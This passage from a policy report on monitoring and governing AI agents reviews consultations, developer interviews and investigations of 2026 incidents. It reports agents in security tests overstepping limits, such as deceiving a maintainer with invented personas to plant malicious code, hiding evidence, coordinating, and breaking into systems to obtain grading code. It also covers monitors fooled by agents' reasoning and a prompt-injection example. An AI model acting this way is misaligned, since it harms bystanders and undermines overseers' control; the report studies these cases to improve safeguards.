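| Refused requests and closed accounts | Measure misuse and how well safeguards work | Developers may look less hard for misuse; attackers may learn from the data |
| Incidents and their effects | Prevent repeated failures | Cost, and disagreement over what counts as an incident |

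Model hosts usually hold the first four kinds of data, and the companies that make applications usually hold the next three. The last two often depend on what people outside those companies observe.

The figures on refused requests and closed accounts would be especially easy to misread. A developer that closes 500 accounts for fraud may have more criminals among its customers than one that closes 50, or it may have looked harder. An agency would need to know how each company searches for misuse before comparing their figures.

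Most of the nine items on the list would apply to a chatbot as well as an agent. Only the extent of tool use specifically concerns actions, and no item would directly show whether people supervise what an agent does. Drawing on Anthropic's studies, an agency could also ask how often users turn off approval, how often they interrupt the agent, and how many irreversible actions take place without a person's involvement. For payments, it could ask how often users approve a change of bank details and later reverse it.

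The agency would have to define these terms so that companies measure the same thing. One developer might count a user as supervising an agent if the user approved its plan at the start. Another might require the user to approve each payment. Their percentages could then differ even if their customers behaved identically.

CAISI found a similar lack of agreement when it consulted people who monitor AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The report organises monitoring problems but doesn't test solutions or measure how common each problem is.

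It can be hard to trace one task from start to finish, because different parts of an AI system may run on different computers, each with its own log. Companies also have reasons not to monitor use or report incidents, since monitoring costs money and reporting may expose them to legal claims or bad publicity. Employees may also use AI on personal accounts that their employer doesn't know about.

Rao and colleagues found that human factors, which include how people interact with a system, made up a larger share of the comments at the workshops than of the published research, while security made up a smaller share. They suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. Participants wanted to know who was using systems, how users' behaviour changed over time and how to collect feedback without annoying people. One participant warned that pop-up surveys tend to attract answers only from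 unhappy people.

For the payments agent, an agency could ask the developer, the product's maker, the manufacturer and the bank to attach the same random reference number to their records of each payment. If a supplier then reported a missing payment, the bank could give the number to the product's maker, which could find the session without searching other customers' records. This would need common technical standards. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes several protocols that companies are developing for agent payments, and card companies' own systems for checking an agent's identity. A shared reference number would be easier to add while companies are still designing these systems.

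## Surveys and calls for evidence

A shared reference number could lead a bank to the session in which a payments agent sent money to a thief. It would help much less if the agent had logged in as a clerk, because every record would then show the clerk's name. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in to online services, warned the US government that companies already run agents this way. Its members report that agents at insurers decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, and that AI assistants at private equity firms use partners' credentials to read email and files during acquisitions. These accounts are second-hand, but an investigator could hardly discover the practice from logs that identify the agent as a person, so someone has to report it.

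Governments can also ask about things that leave no useful record. A manufacturer may plan to raise the limit on what its agent can pay without approval. A clerk may have stopped a payment to a thief only because the real supplier happened to phone that morning, but the log records an ordinary cancellation. The manufacturer and the developer may each assume that the other is watching for fraud. A company that decided against using an agent has no logs, but its reason may be a risk that others have missed.

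### The US request for information

In January 2026, CAISI used NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to ask the public about the security of agents. The request invited comments until March 9, particularly from developers, deployers and security researchers, and encouraged respondents to give concrete examples. It contained 24 main questions in five groups and suggested nine for people with little time.

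| Subject | What CAISI wanted to know | Suggested priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | How threats to agents differ from threats to ordinary software, how they are changing, and whether they discourage adoption | 2 of 5 |
| Security practices | Which safeguards work, how mature they are, and which existing guidelines companies follow | 2 of 5 |
| Assessment | How to find weaknesses during development, detect incidents later, and judge a particular agent's security | 2 of 4 |
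| Deployment environments | How to restrict and monitor an agent's surroundings, and how to undo its unwanted actions | 3 of 5 |
| Other considerations | Where work with government is most urgent, what to research, and what other countries do | 0 of 5 |

The nine priorities didn't include the question about barriers to adoption or one about how agents deal with people who aren't their users, such as the manufacturer's suppliers.

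The request covered harm from a model that nobody has attacked, such as one that pursues the wrong objective. But it mentioned people mainly as a safeguard, approving important actions, and none of its questions covered how their supervision changes as they get used to an agent. According to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the answers would inform voluntary guidelines and CAISI's research and tests.

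NIST warned that it would post all relevant comments online without redaction, and told people to leave out confidential business information. Publishing the comments lets anyone check who asked for what, but it also gives companies a good reason not to describe near misses, such as an agent almost paying a thief.

More than 930 organisations and individuals commented, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review for the Technology Policy Institute, counts over 80 substantive comments but doesn't explain what made a comment substantive. The commenters it lists include model developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as security companies, banks, defence contractors, trade associations, universities and think tanks. California's privacy regulator also commented. The list appears to include no trade unions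 or consumer groups.

### Agreement and self-interest in the replies

In May, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, AI 800-5). It reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats, that security concerns are a barrier to adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information, and promote standards.

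The agreement about new threats is weaker evidence than it sounds, because CAISI asked which threats are "unique" to agents, and people who saw nothing new had less reason to reply. Many respondents also sell security products. To learn how much these concerns delay adoption, CAISI would need to ask a sample of companies what they had postponed and why. The think tank CNAS (2026) expects that without mature security frameworks, adoption will either stall from too much caution or continue unchecked until a serious breach.

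Wallsten and Oh Lam interpret the filings in broadly the same way as NIST, but they name the organisations behind each position. Filers most often asked NIST to extend its existing security guidance to agents instead of creating a separate framework. They agreed that agent hijacking was the main threat. Several, including Perplexity and the Frontier Model Forum, wanted at least one fixed control outside the model, because an attacker may get around the model's refusals.

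Knowing who made each proposal helps readers judge it. Okta, which sells identity software, wants agents to have their own digital identities. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. Separate identities would solve the problem of agents logged in as insurance adjusters, but a company's support for an approach tied to its own business is poor evidence that the approach is the best one.

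Admissions against the filer's own interests deserve more weight. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, acknowledges in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that models present risks that traditional security methods were not designed to address. It also reports significant gaps in guidance on how companies should give agents access to tools. Even these admissions aren't entirely against developers' interests, since developers could use them to shift responsibility to their customers.

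Some filings exposed confusion about duties. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both think federal guidance on security incidents fits poorly when an authorised agent causes harm. In the payments case, the agent had permission to change bank details and nobody broke into the manufacturer's systems, so an official might not know whether to record the loss as a security incident. Princeton CITP (2026), a university research centre, argues that unreliable behaviour is a security vulnerability even without an attacker. On that view, security incident statistics should also include cases where an agent pays the wrong supplier by mistake.

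Other filings described plans and practical needs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that more banks want to use agents to exchange assets, and that two banking associations asked for reference material on dealing securely with the other party to an exchange. A count of published tools wouldn't show such plans. CRA (2026), which represents computing researchers, asked NIST to turn "human-in-the-loop" into specific, testable practices. For coding agents, it wants NIST to define who is accountable, when someone must approve the work, and how to measure whether oversight is adequate. An experiment with clerks could provide such a measure for payments.

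The responses also included a good deal of lobbying. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving privacy or security. TechNet, another industry group, feared that premature mandates would freeze security practices before anyone knew which worked best. These are reasonable arguments about regulation, but they contain little evidence about how agents fail, and they were addressed to an agency that can't impose rules on companies.

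The trade groups still had reason to care. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that courts may treat a voluntary NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care, and that insurers and government buyers may require it. A company whose design became the standard for agent identity would gain a lasting advantage. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that one firm could capture the process now, because the filers work on so many different parts of the technology. That variety offers less protection against preferences most of the companies share, such as favoring voluntary guidance.

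### What UK firms told four regulators

The DRCF's inquiry looked beyond security, to match the wider remits of the forum's four members. The DRCF issued a public call for views on agents in autumn 2025. That October it also launched the Thematic Innovation Hub, which brings regulators and firms together informally. The Hub's first series, on agents, included a webinar, policy sessions, and roundtables in London and Edinburgh.

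According to DRCF (2026), one problem that emerged was that agents act much faster than companies' governance processes can review their actions. Releasing new capabilities in steps and monitoring them in real time might help. Another problem was that an agent may keep working after the user's purpose has ended. For example, an agent told to find a mortgage could lose its authority once the user has one.

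Firms asked the regulators for consistent positions and common standards. They wanted their duties to depend on what a system does and how independently it acts, rather than whether someone calls it an agent. They also wanted more clarity about who is responsible when another company's agent works inside their systems. Small firms needed help with data protection law.

An example in the DRCF's March 2026 foresight paper explains the request for consistency. A retailer's assistant that recommends products, arranges refunds and offers store credit could concern all four regulators at once. If it also searches other shops' websites to compare prices, it might count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act, and its provider would then have to assess the risk of users encountering illegal content.

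The regulators identified several risks beyond compliance. A business could become dependent on one supplier's agents. Agents that set prices could learn to collude without being told to, though researchers have seen this only in controlled settings. A shopping assistant could steer people towards a platform's preferred products, leading sellers to compete for its recommendation instead of offering a better deal. Highly personalised messages could exploit people's weaknesses. Customers might also struggle to challenge an agent's decision to refuse a refund.

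A company is unlikely to volunteer that its shopping agent favours commercial partners. The regulators didn't depend on companies to admit this, because they also reviewed published research, wrote future scenarios and held workshops with their own specialists. The paper's discussion of emerging risks mostly cites research and official reports, so it is hard to tell which risks, if any, the regulators learned about from the call for views.

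The paper leaves out broader social and environmental concerns, presumably including job losses, because they fall outside the remits of the competition regulator and the three others that ran the inquiry. Those regulators will naturally find problems they can address, and some other body would have to look for the rest.

### Which risks developers notice

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He et al., 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had worked on reducing the risks of agents. Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles that concerned them most from a list that included privacy, accountability and human wellbeing. They then rated how relevant the associated risks were to their product.

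In an interview of about an hour, the developers ranked five of the risks they had rated as relevant and explained the order. They also drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce. The risk goes in the middle, with its causes and the measures to prevent them on one side, and its consequences and the measures to limit them on the other.

Nineteen developers were concerned about inaccurate models, whose errors can build up over a long task. Sixteen were concerned about actions that nobody could properly explain or trace, and 14 about leaks of company or personal information. In setting priorities, the developers mostly considered the agent's performance, whether customers would adopt it, and whether it met legal requirements. They paid less attention to broader effects such as job loss and users' privacy.

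The finding about privacy is consistent with 14 people worrying about leaks. A developer can work hard to keep a customer's account number from an outside tool, because clients ask about it, and never question whether the agent should be reading the customer's whole inbox. Lee and colleagues contrast the developers' priorities with a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, in which job availability and privacy were among the public's top concerns about AI. They suggest that teams organise their search for risks around the product, but don't conclude that developers were unaware of these harms.

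The interviews also produced details that a company might leave out of a public filing. A cybersecurity team had flagged one developer's agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", an action that could wipe a computer's files. In testing, the same developer found that an attacker could take over the agent and then the system it ran on. Lee and colleagues had promised to remove identifying details from the recordings, which probably made interviewees more willing to describe such problems.

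Responsibility was unclear even within one company. Fifteen developers said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to fall outside their role. One regarded the agent as a tool and thought the office worker using it would be to blame if it worked badly. Another said a company shouldn't fire an employee for an agent's mistake. A manufacturer and its software supplier could easily have the same disagreement about who is to blame for a missing payment.

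Twenty-two developers also said that reducing risks added to engineering costs, and 12 described a trade-off with the agent's performance. Many of the measures worked by limiting the agent's autonomy. For instance, one team replaced a flexible system with a predefined workflow.

A government that relies on developers' reports will hear most about failures that hurt the product. Some risks to people look like success to the developer. For example, if a clerk stops checking payments, invoices go out faster and the clerk complains less about the software. One IBM developer had put off work on the risk that an agent would exploit users' trust because it came much later on the product's road map.

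Interviewing more developers solves only part of this problem. Suppose 5% of developers know of a particular weakness. A random sample of 35 has about an 83% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in five of those who know would mention it, the chance of hearing about it falls to about 30%, and the researchers would need about 180 interviews to get back to 83%. If developers don't think of the weakness as a risk, more interviews with them are unlikely to reveal it.

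The study's sample was not random, and Lee and colleagues note that the developers they recruited may be more aware of risks than most, which suggests that the gaps could be larger elsewhere. IBM also has an internal AI ethics board, which many smaller developers lack. The three researchers who coded the interviews worked for IBM at the time, though they discussed the themes with co-authors who didn't. The counts show how many people raised a subject, but they are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs.

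### Hearing from the people who don't reply

Self-selection can make a problem look rarer or more common in a consultation than it really is. Suppose 1,000 companies use payments agents, and 100 of them, or 10%, have nearly paid a thief. Of the other 900, 10% reply to a call for evidence. If embarrassment makes the 100 half as likely to reply, about 5% of the replies will come from companies with a near miss. If the experience makes them twice as likely to reply, about 18% will.

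Ordinary users are harder to reach because few follow government notices, and most could not answer a question about the maturity of security controls. When individuals do reply, they often raise different subjects. Imbue's *The need for trust* used a language model to analyse about 1,200 individual comments on an earlier US consultation about AI accountability. The comments were overwhelmingly negative and raised job loss and copyright much more than discrimination or uncontrollable systems. Such comments can show officials which subjects the expert filings leave out, but not how common these worries are, because these people also chose to write in.

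An agency studying payments agents could draw a random sample of companies that use them and interview a clerk and a manager at each, with a promise of confidentiality. It would do better to ask about events than about risks, because a clerk who has no opinion on agent security can probably still remember the last time they stopped a payment and what made them check it.

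## Investigations of agent incidents

A clerk who remembers stopping an agent's payment can explain what looked wrong, but usually not why the agent tried to make it. Investigators can learn more by combining what people noticed with the agent's records. They had several chances to do this in the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked real people and companies during security tests, including one run by UK AISI.

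### What one case can show

A report of one incident, like a doctor's report of a drug's side effect, can reveal an unexpected problem but cannot show how common it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a similar point about tests of AI, which show that a system can do at least the tasks it completes but leave it unclear how far that ability carries over to other situations.

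Suppose investigators reconstruct how a payments agent sent money to a thief. The log shows that the agent read a forged email, found a note requiring a manager to approve new bank details, wrote that the note was out of date, and changed the account. This proves that the agent can set aside a written rule, so the developer can start on a fix. But investigators can't tell whether the agent does this in one session in ten or one in a million unless they also know how many sessions contained such a note and how many thefts nobody reported.

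The agent's explanation may also be wrong. It might have changed the account whatever the note said and given a different explanation. To check, investigators can rerun the session from that point with the note dated yesterday. If the agent still pays, the age of the note probably wasn't the reason.

### UK AISI's July 2026 test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, done to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing hacking skills. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Agents using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

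In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project, software that anyone can use and offer to improve. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Another member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

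UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But it acknowledges that the agents came close to succeeding in several cases, and that vigilant people, rather than a technical barrier, stopped them. The maintainer had never agreed to take part in a test.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block dangerous activity, to measure the models' full abilities. Both choices were common practice. No agent broke out of its test environment or attacked UK AISI's other systems.

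The unsanctioned actions began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, UK AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. UK AISI told GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and published its account on August 4.

That first account lists several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had no solution within the rules. Other agents had correct instructions and still went outside the test. Nobody had told any of them to deceive people, or told them what they must not do online. UK AISI also admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It had some warning, because on July 21, four days before the first of these actions, it had reported finding cheating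 in all its cyber capability evaluations.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. That early run may therefore have raised the count. If the runs had been independent, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%.

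The five models with no unsanctioned actions aren't necessarily safer. They had 44 runs between them, an average of about nine each. A model that took unsanctioned actions in a quarter of its runs would have about an 8% chance of taking none in nine runs.

These rates also don't apply to ordinary use. UK AISI notes that the tested configurations aren't commercially available, and it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Some customers may be closer to the test conditions, since iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation, without the classifiers on its public counterpart. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions media reports that an agent in Australia, whose user wanted a place in an early gym class, hacked the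 gym's system and removed another person's booking. This is a second-hand account of one case, but it involved an everyday task.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it really believed they were, better information should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by returning to the moment just before the agent submitted the malicious code.

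An agent on a long task can't keep its whole history in its context, so it periodically writes a summary and continues from that. The UK AISI researchers rewrote the parts of this summary that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The agent continued from each version in an imitation environment without internet access. Separately, the researchers asked the agent whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

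With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as carrying on. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it carried on in three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues are concerned about those three runs, but the drop from 25 to three is just as informative. Facts about the victim made almost no difference to the agent's behavior, while a direct prohibition usually stopped the agent. The agents in July had no such prohibition. This suggests that, for a payments agent, a rule against changing bank details would work better than a reminder that suppliers are real businesses. A 12% failure rate would still be far too high for payments, so the software should enforce the rule as well.

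Other models had the same gap between words and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The researchers also collected 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file showing that the project used an AI coding tool, though many human programmers use one. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, but that was the actual year.

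All the clearly bad arguments supported the conclusion that let the agent continue. A careless reasoner would presumably also make some mistakes that favored stopping. Mythos 5 also made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

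This diagnosis relies on what the model wrote, which may not reflect what caused its actions. The result from the edited summaries is stronger because it relies on what the model did after the evidence changed.

### What the two investigators concluded

Anthropic ran its own investigation and published it on the same day in October. The two teams shared findings as they worked. They had agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group could read versions with sensitive details removed. UK AISI could also read the models' full reasoning, so it could see how Mythos 5 explained away evidence. Without the reasoning, it could have seen only that the model ignored the evidence.

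Anthropic had already learned to distrust a model's account of itself. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during its security tests. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless about harm.

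Some of the new evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the task history. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the model could evidently interpret the signs when it had no unfinished task that depended on the answer.

Both investigators therefore think that Mythos 5's reasoning favoured continuing, and both found it the worst of the models they tested. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also judged the model's conduct in UK AISI's test to be severe overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic had found no attempts to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents in the four incidents in its September assessment, but the agents in UK AISI's test did both.

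Two replays differ on how much evidence it takes to stop Mythos 5. In a replay of one of Anthropic's incidents, the model stopped when it had unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet. In UK AISI's replay, 16 clarifications weren't enough to stop it. The scenarios were different, so both results could be right.

They also differ on the role of training. UK AISI suspects that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them complete a task, but says it lacks the information to check. Anthropic, which has that information, found examples of biased reasoning in its training records. These didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests to Anthropic that its training environments don't directly encourage the behaviour. It found no single root cause for the behaviour.

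That counts against the simplest version of UK AISI's theory, but a habit could also come from an earlier stage of training or from the examples a model started with. Anthropic was also studying its own product. If it gave outside researchers a sample of those training records, they could at least check how it counted biased reasoning.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had a larger incident in July. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), published by Redwood Research and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

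About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could have detected an intruder, but it would have needed OpenAI's records to learn any of this. The motive affects the remedy, because agents looking for the scoring rules would have had reason to keep looking even if OpenAI had locked the answers away.

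OpenAI reported that on July 19, five agents built on others' work to run commands on its own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, November 2026).

The 700 attackers could read each other's messages, so they are one case with many participants. They are much weaker evidence of how often such attacks happen than 700 separate cases would be.

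Anthropic says METR will be able to investigate Anthropic's four incidents by reading transcripts, including those from outside the period of the incidents, and questioning employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it considers necessary. UK AISI is also giving METR its transcripts for an independent review.

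The arrangement proved useful before METR had reached any conclusions. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that their first search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. Only about 2% of those transcripts showed signs of internet access, so four incidents in 481 million is a poor guide to what an agent will do when it has internet access and a task it can't solve.

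Governments learned about these cases at different speeds. UK AISI knew about its own incident on the morning its security team noticed the traffic. Officials depend on companies to report incidents inside the company, whether voluntarily or because a law requires it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's technical report on the break-in and METR's review, which both came out in August. UK AISI still had enough information to test OpenAI's next major model for similar behaviour before its public release.

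### Testing GPT-6 Astra in simulation

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on September 28, describes tests in which the institute gave GPT-6 Astra security challenges. Other AI models simulated every website, person and computer response, so nothing Astra did could affect real people. Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

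Järviniemi and colleagues later compared eight models on 100 such scenarios. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge, because a similar summary had contributed to the July incident. The researchers recorded how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and why it didn't in the other cases.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
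|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
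| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained because it predicted that the attack would fail. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might have gone ahead. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of room to continue in 153 of its 200 runs.

The simulations show that the July attack wasn't peculiar to one run or one company's model. They don't show how often such attacks happen in real use, because the researchers chose situations resembling one that had already gone wrong.

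Astra's score is particularly hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, it correctly wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might not have attacked if they had been real. But Mythos 5 had written the same thing in July about real people, and OpenAI has found models claiming to be in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that the situation is simulated. Astra's attacks also broke the limits of its task, whether or not the targets existed.

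OpenAI came to a more favourable conclusion, reporting in its safety overview of Astra that the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, since violations can become less common overall while one kind becomes more common. On September 9, six days after first publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests and added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

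Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, avoided harmful actions in nearly all of UK AISI's simulations. In a simulation that Anthropic based on its own incidents, they still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI differ on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, and suggested that this might account for some of the change. UK AISI found that the newer models were much quicker to suspect a test of their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. Both explanations could be partly right, and UK AISI doesn't think its data can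 separate them.

### Making the tests safer

The July incident complicates the case for the 2024 proposal, because a government body caused it while doing the kind of work the proposal recommends. The test was both informative and dangerous because developers had let UK AISI switch off their filters, the task was difficult, and the agents had the internet access that a human attacker would have.

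UK AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In August, UK AISI announced that staff would have to justify any internet access and that finer controls would limit what agents could reach. It also promised monitoring that could block an action during a run, checks that each task can be solved within the rules, and an audit of past tests for similar behaviour. On October 1, UK AISI published an update on the changes it had made and the work remaining.

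Anthropic has also tightened its rules for outside partners, who must now meet set requirements before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. This should prevent some accidents, but it may make it harder for small institutes with few security staff to take part.

An agent's bad reasoning can mislead the software that monitors it. Anthropic tried several monitors on the records of its own incidents. One that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that everything was simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A company with a payments agent could avoid the problem by checking each account number against an approved list, whatever reason the agent gives for changing it.

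Full simulation is the safest option for people outside the test, but it yields less evidence. An institute can use it to learn how an agent treats real people only if the agent mistakes the simulation for reality, which GPT-6 Astra usually did not do.

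## Turning findings into advice for companies and individuals

A well-run test helps the manufacturer only if someone changes the product or explains what to do differently. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent within a business day because it ran the product, but it can't decide who at the manufacturer approves payments or whether a clerk phones the supplier before paying. The 2024 proposal therefore also recommends that governments and developers find ways for companies and individuals to adapt. It cites a framework for this that Jamie Bernardi, one of its three authors, also worked on.

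### Reducing harm without changing the model

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability, taking the capability and its spread as given. Phoning a supplier before changing its bank details counts as adaptation in this sense, but training a model to ignore planted instructions does not, because it changes the model.

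Their framework describes harm as a chain of events: somebody develops a system, the system spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. Defence stops that use from causing the first harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal sensitive information. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and by letting very few people open the most sensitive files. It can also keep false documents on its servers, so that if the criminal gets in anyway, the stolen material is less useful.

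They want more adaptation mainly because controlling AI at its source gets harder as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Governments can't easily oversee every small developer, and people who download a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

Companies and individuals need to adapt to agents even if a few large developers continue to dominate, because attackers can still hijack the best models some of the time. How much a hijacked agent can do depends largely on the permissions its user gave it.

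To adapt, a society has to identify a risk, compare possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. It then starts again with whatever risk remains. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep repeating this cycle. They warn that good evidence isn't enough, since societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

Later work has tried to make resilience measurable. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) first defines the outcome of interest and the capacities likely to affect it, then designs measures of them. For agents, one measure might be the share of banks that can stop an agent's payments without freezing the customer's card.

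### A hijacked shopping agent

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy running shoes for under £100. On a genuine shop's website, a criminal has posted a review with hidden text that tells agents to buy from a fake shop instead. The agent pays the fake shop £95 and reports that the shoes are on their way.

The dangerous use is planting the review, the first harm is the payment, and the wider damage includes anything the criminal later does with the card details. Four parties could each do something about it:

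| Who | Task | Type of adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Remove reviews that contain hidden instructions | Avoidance |
| Developer | Show the shop's name and ask before paying a shop the user hasn't used before | Defence |
| User | Read the request and refuse an unfamiliar shop | Defence |
| Bank | Issue a card number that works once, up to £100, and refund proven fraud | Remedy |

Suppose criminals post 10,000 such reviews and merchants remove 80% of them. If each of the other 2,000 reaches one agent, and 5% of those agents obey it, 100 users receive a request to pay a fake shop. If 60% of those users refuse, 40 pay. If the bank refunds half of those 40, 20 people lose money.

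If the stages fail independently, halving the failure rate at any one of them would halve the number of victims, so better screening of reviews could prevent as much harm as a much harder improvement to the model. But a fake shop that looks convincing to the agent will probably look convincing to the user too, so more people would lose money than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

The tasks also depend on each other. For example, the bank can't easily decide on a refund unless the developer keeps a record of why the agent chose that shop.

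### Official advice for companies

Cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on May 1, 2026 (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) contains separate advice for developers, vendors and the organisations that operate agents.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had already published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

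In the UK, the DRCF regulators' foresight paper summarises the legal duties of companies that use agents, though it isn't policy. It also refers these companies to a consumer law guide from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and to guidance on automated decisions from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator.

| Source | Most concrete instructions | Evidence from work with developers |
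|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and allies | Use agents only for low-risk tasks; give each agent its own identity; require human approval for high-impact actions; don't let agents alter logs | No joint tests cited |
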